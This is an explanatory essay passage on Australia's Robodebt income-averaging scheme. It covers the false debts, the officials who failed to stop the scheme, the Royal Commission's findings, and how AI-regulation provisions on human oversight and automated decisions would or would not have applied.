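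In a hypothetical example, a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging this income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and issues a demand for A$2,600 that the student doesn't owe.

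The officer had contributed information that the computer lacked. A reviewer who only checked the computer's work would have found the division correct and approved the debt. Restoring the officers' investigations would also have defeated the scheme's purpose. Officers had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the system started that many in a week. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Commission also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after being pursued for debts.

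Many people had a chance to stop the scheme.

| Who | What they knew or did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers, 2014 | Advised that averaging did not fit the law | Officials left the problem out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
| Scott Morrison, the responsible minister, 2015 | Had read that the plan would need new legislation | Took a proposal to Cabinet that said it would not |
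| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, 2017 | Warned senior managers that the system was raising false debts | Managers continued |
| Terry Carney, a tribunal member, 2017 | Ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed the system |
| The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, 2017 | Examined the scheme | Officials misled the investigation, and its report did not settle whether the scheme was legal |
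| An outside law firm, 2018 | Advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful | The department never asked for a final version |

The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejects this finding. The Commission also found that the department's most senior official knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent because the minister wanted the scheme and the promised savings depended on averaging.

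Those savings were already in the government's budget, so anyone who stopped the scheme would have had to explain a large gap. Staff who saw the false debts couldn't stop them, and the senior officials who could had reasons not to look closely. Carney could cancel the debt in a case before the tribunal but not the thousands of others like it. Since the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, the department could avoid a public precedent by not appealing. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when its faults had become apparent. Instead, ministers attacked critics in the media and maintained that nothing had changed. The government didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that the practice was unlawful and when the government was about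 to concede a court case.

Article 14 would probably not have applied to Robodebt, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A law like Article 22 would have been more relevant, since many of the debts were automated decisions with serious effects. Even then, a right to human intervention would have helped only one person at a time. The Royal Commission recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions in plain language, open them to independent experts, and consider a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. Such an auditor could have demanded the 2014 legal advice and examined all the debts together, which no caseworker or tribunal member could do.
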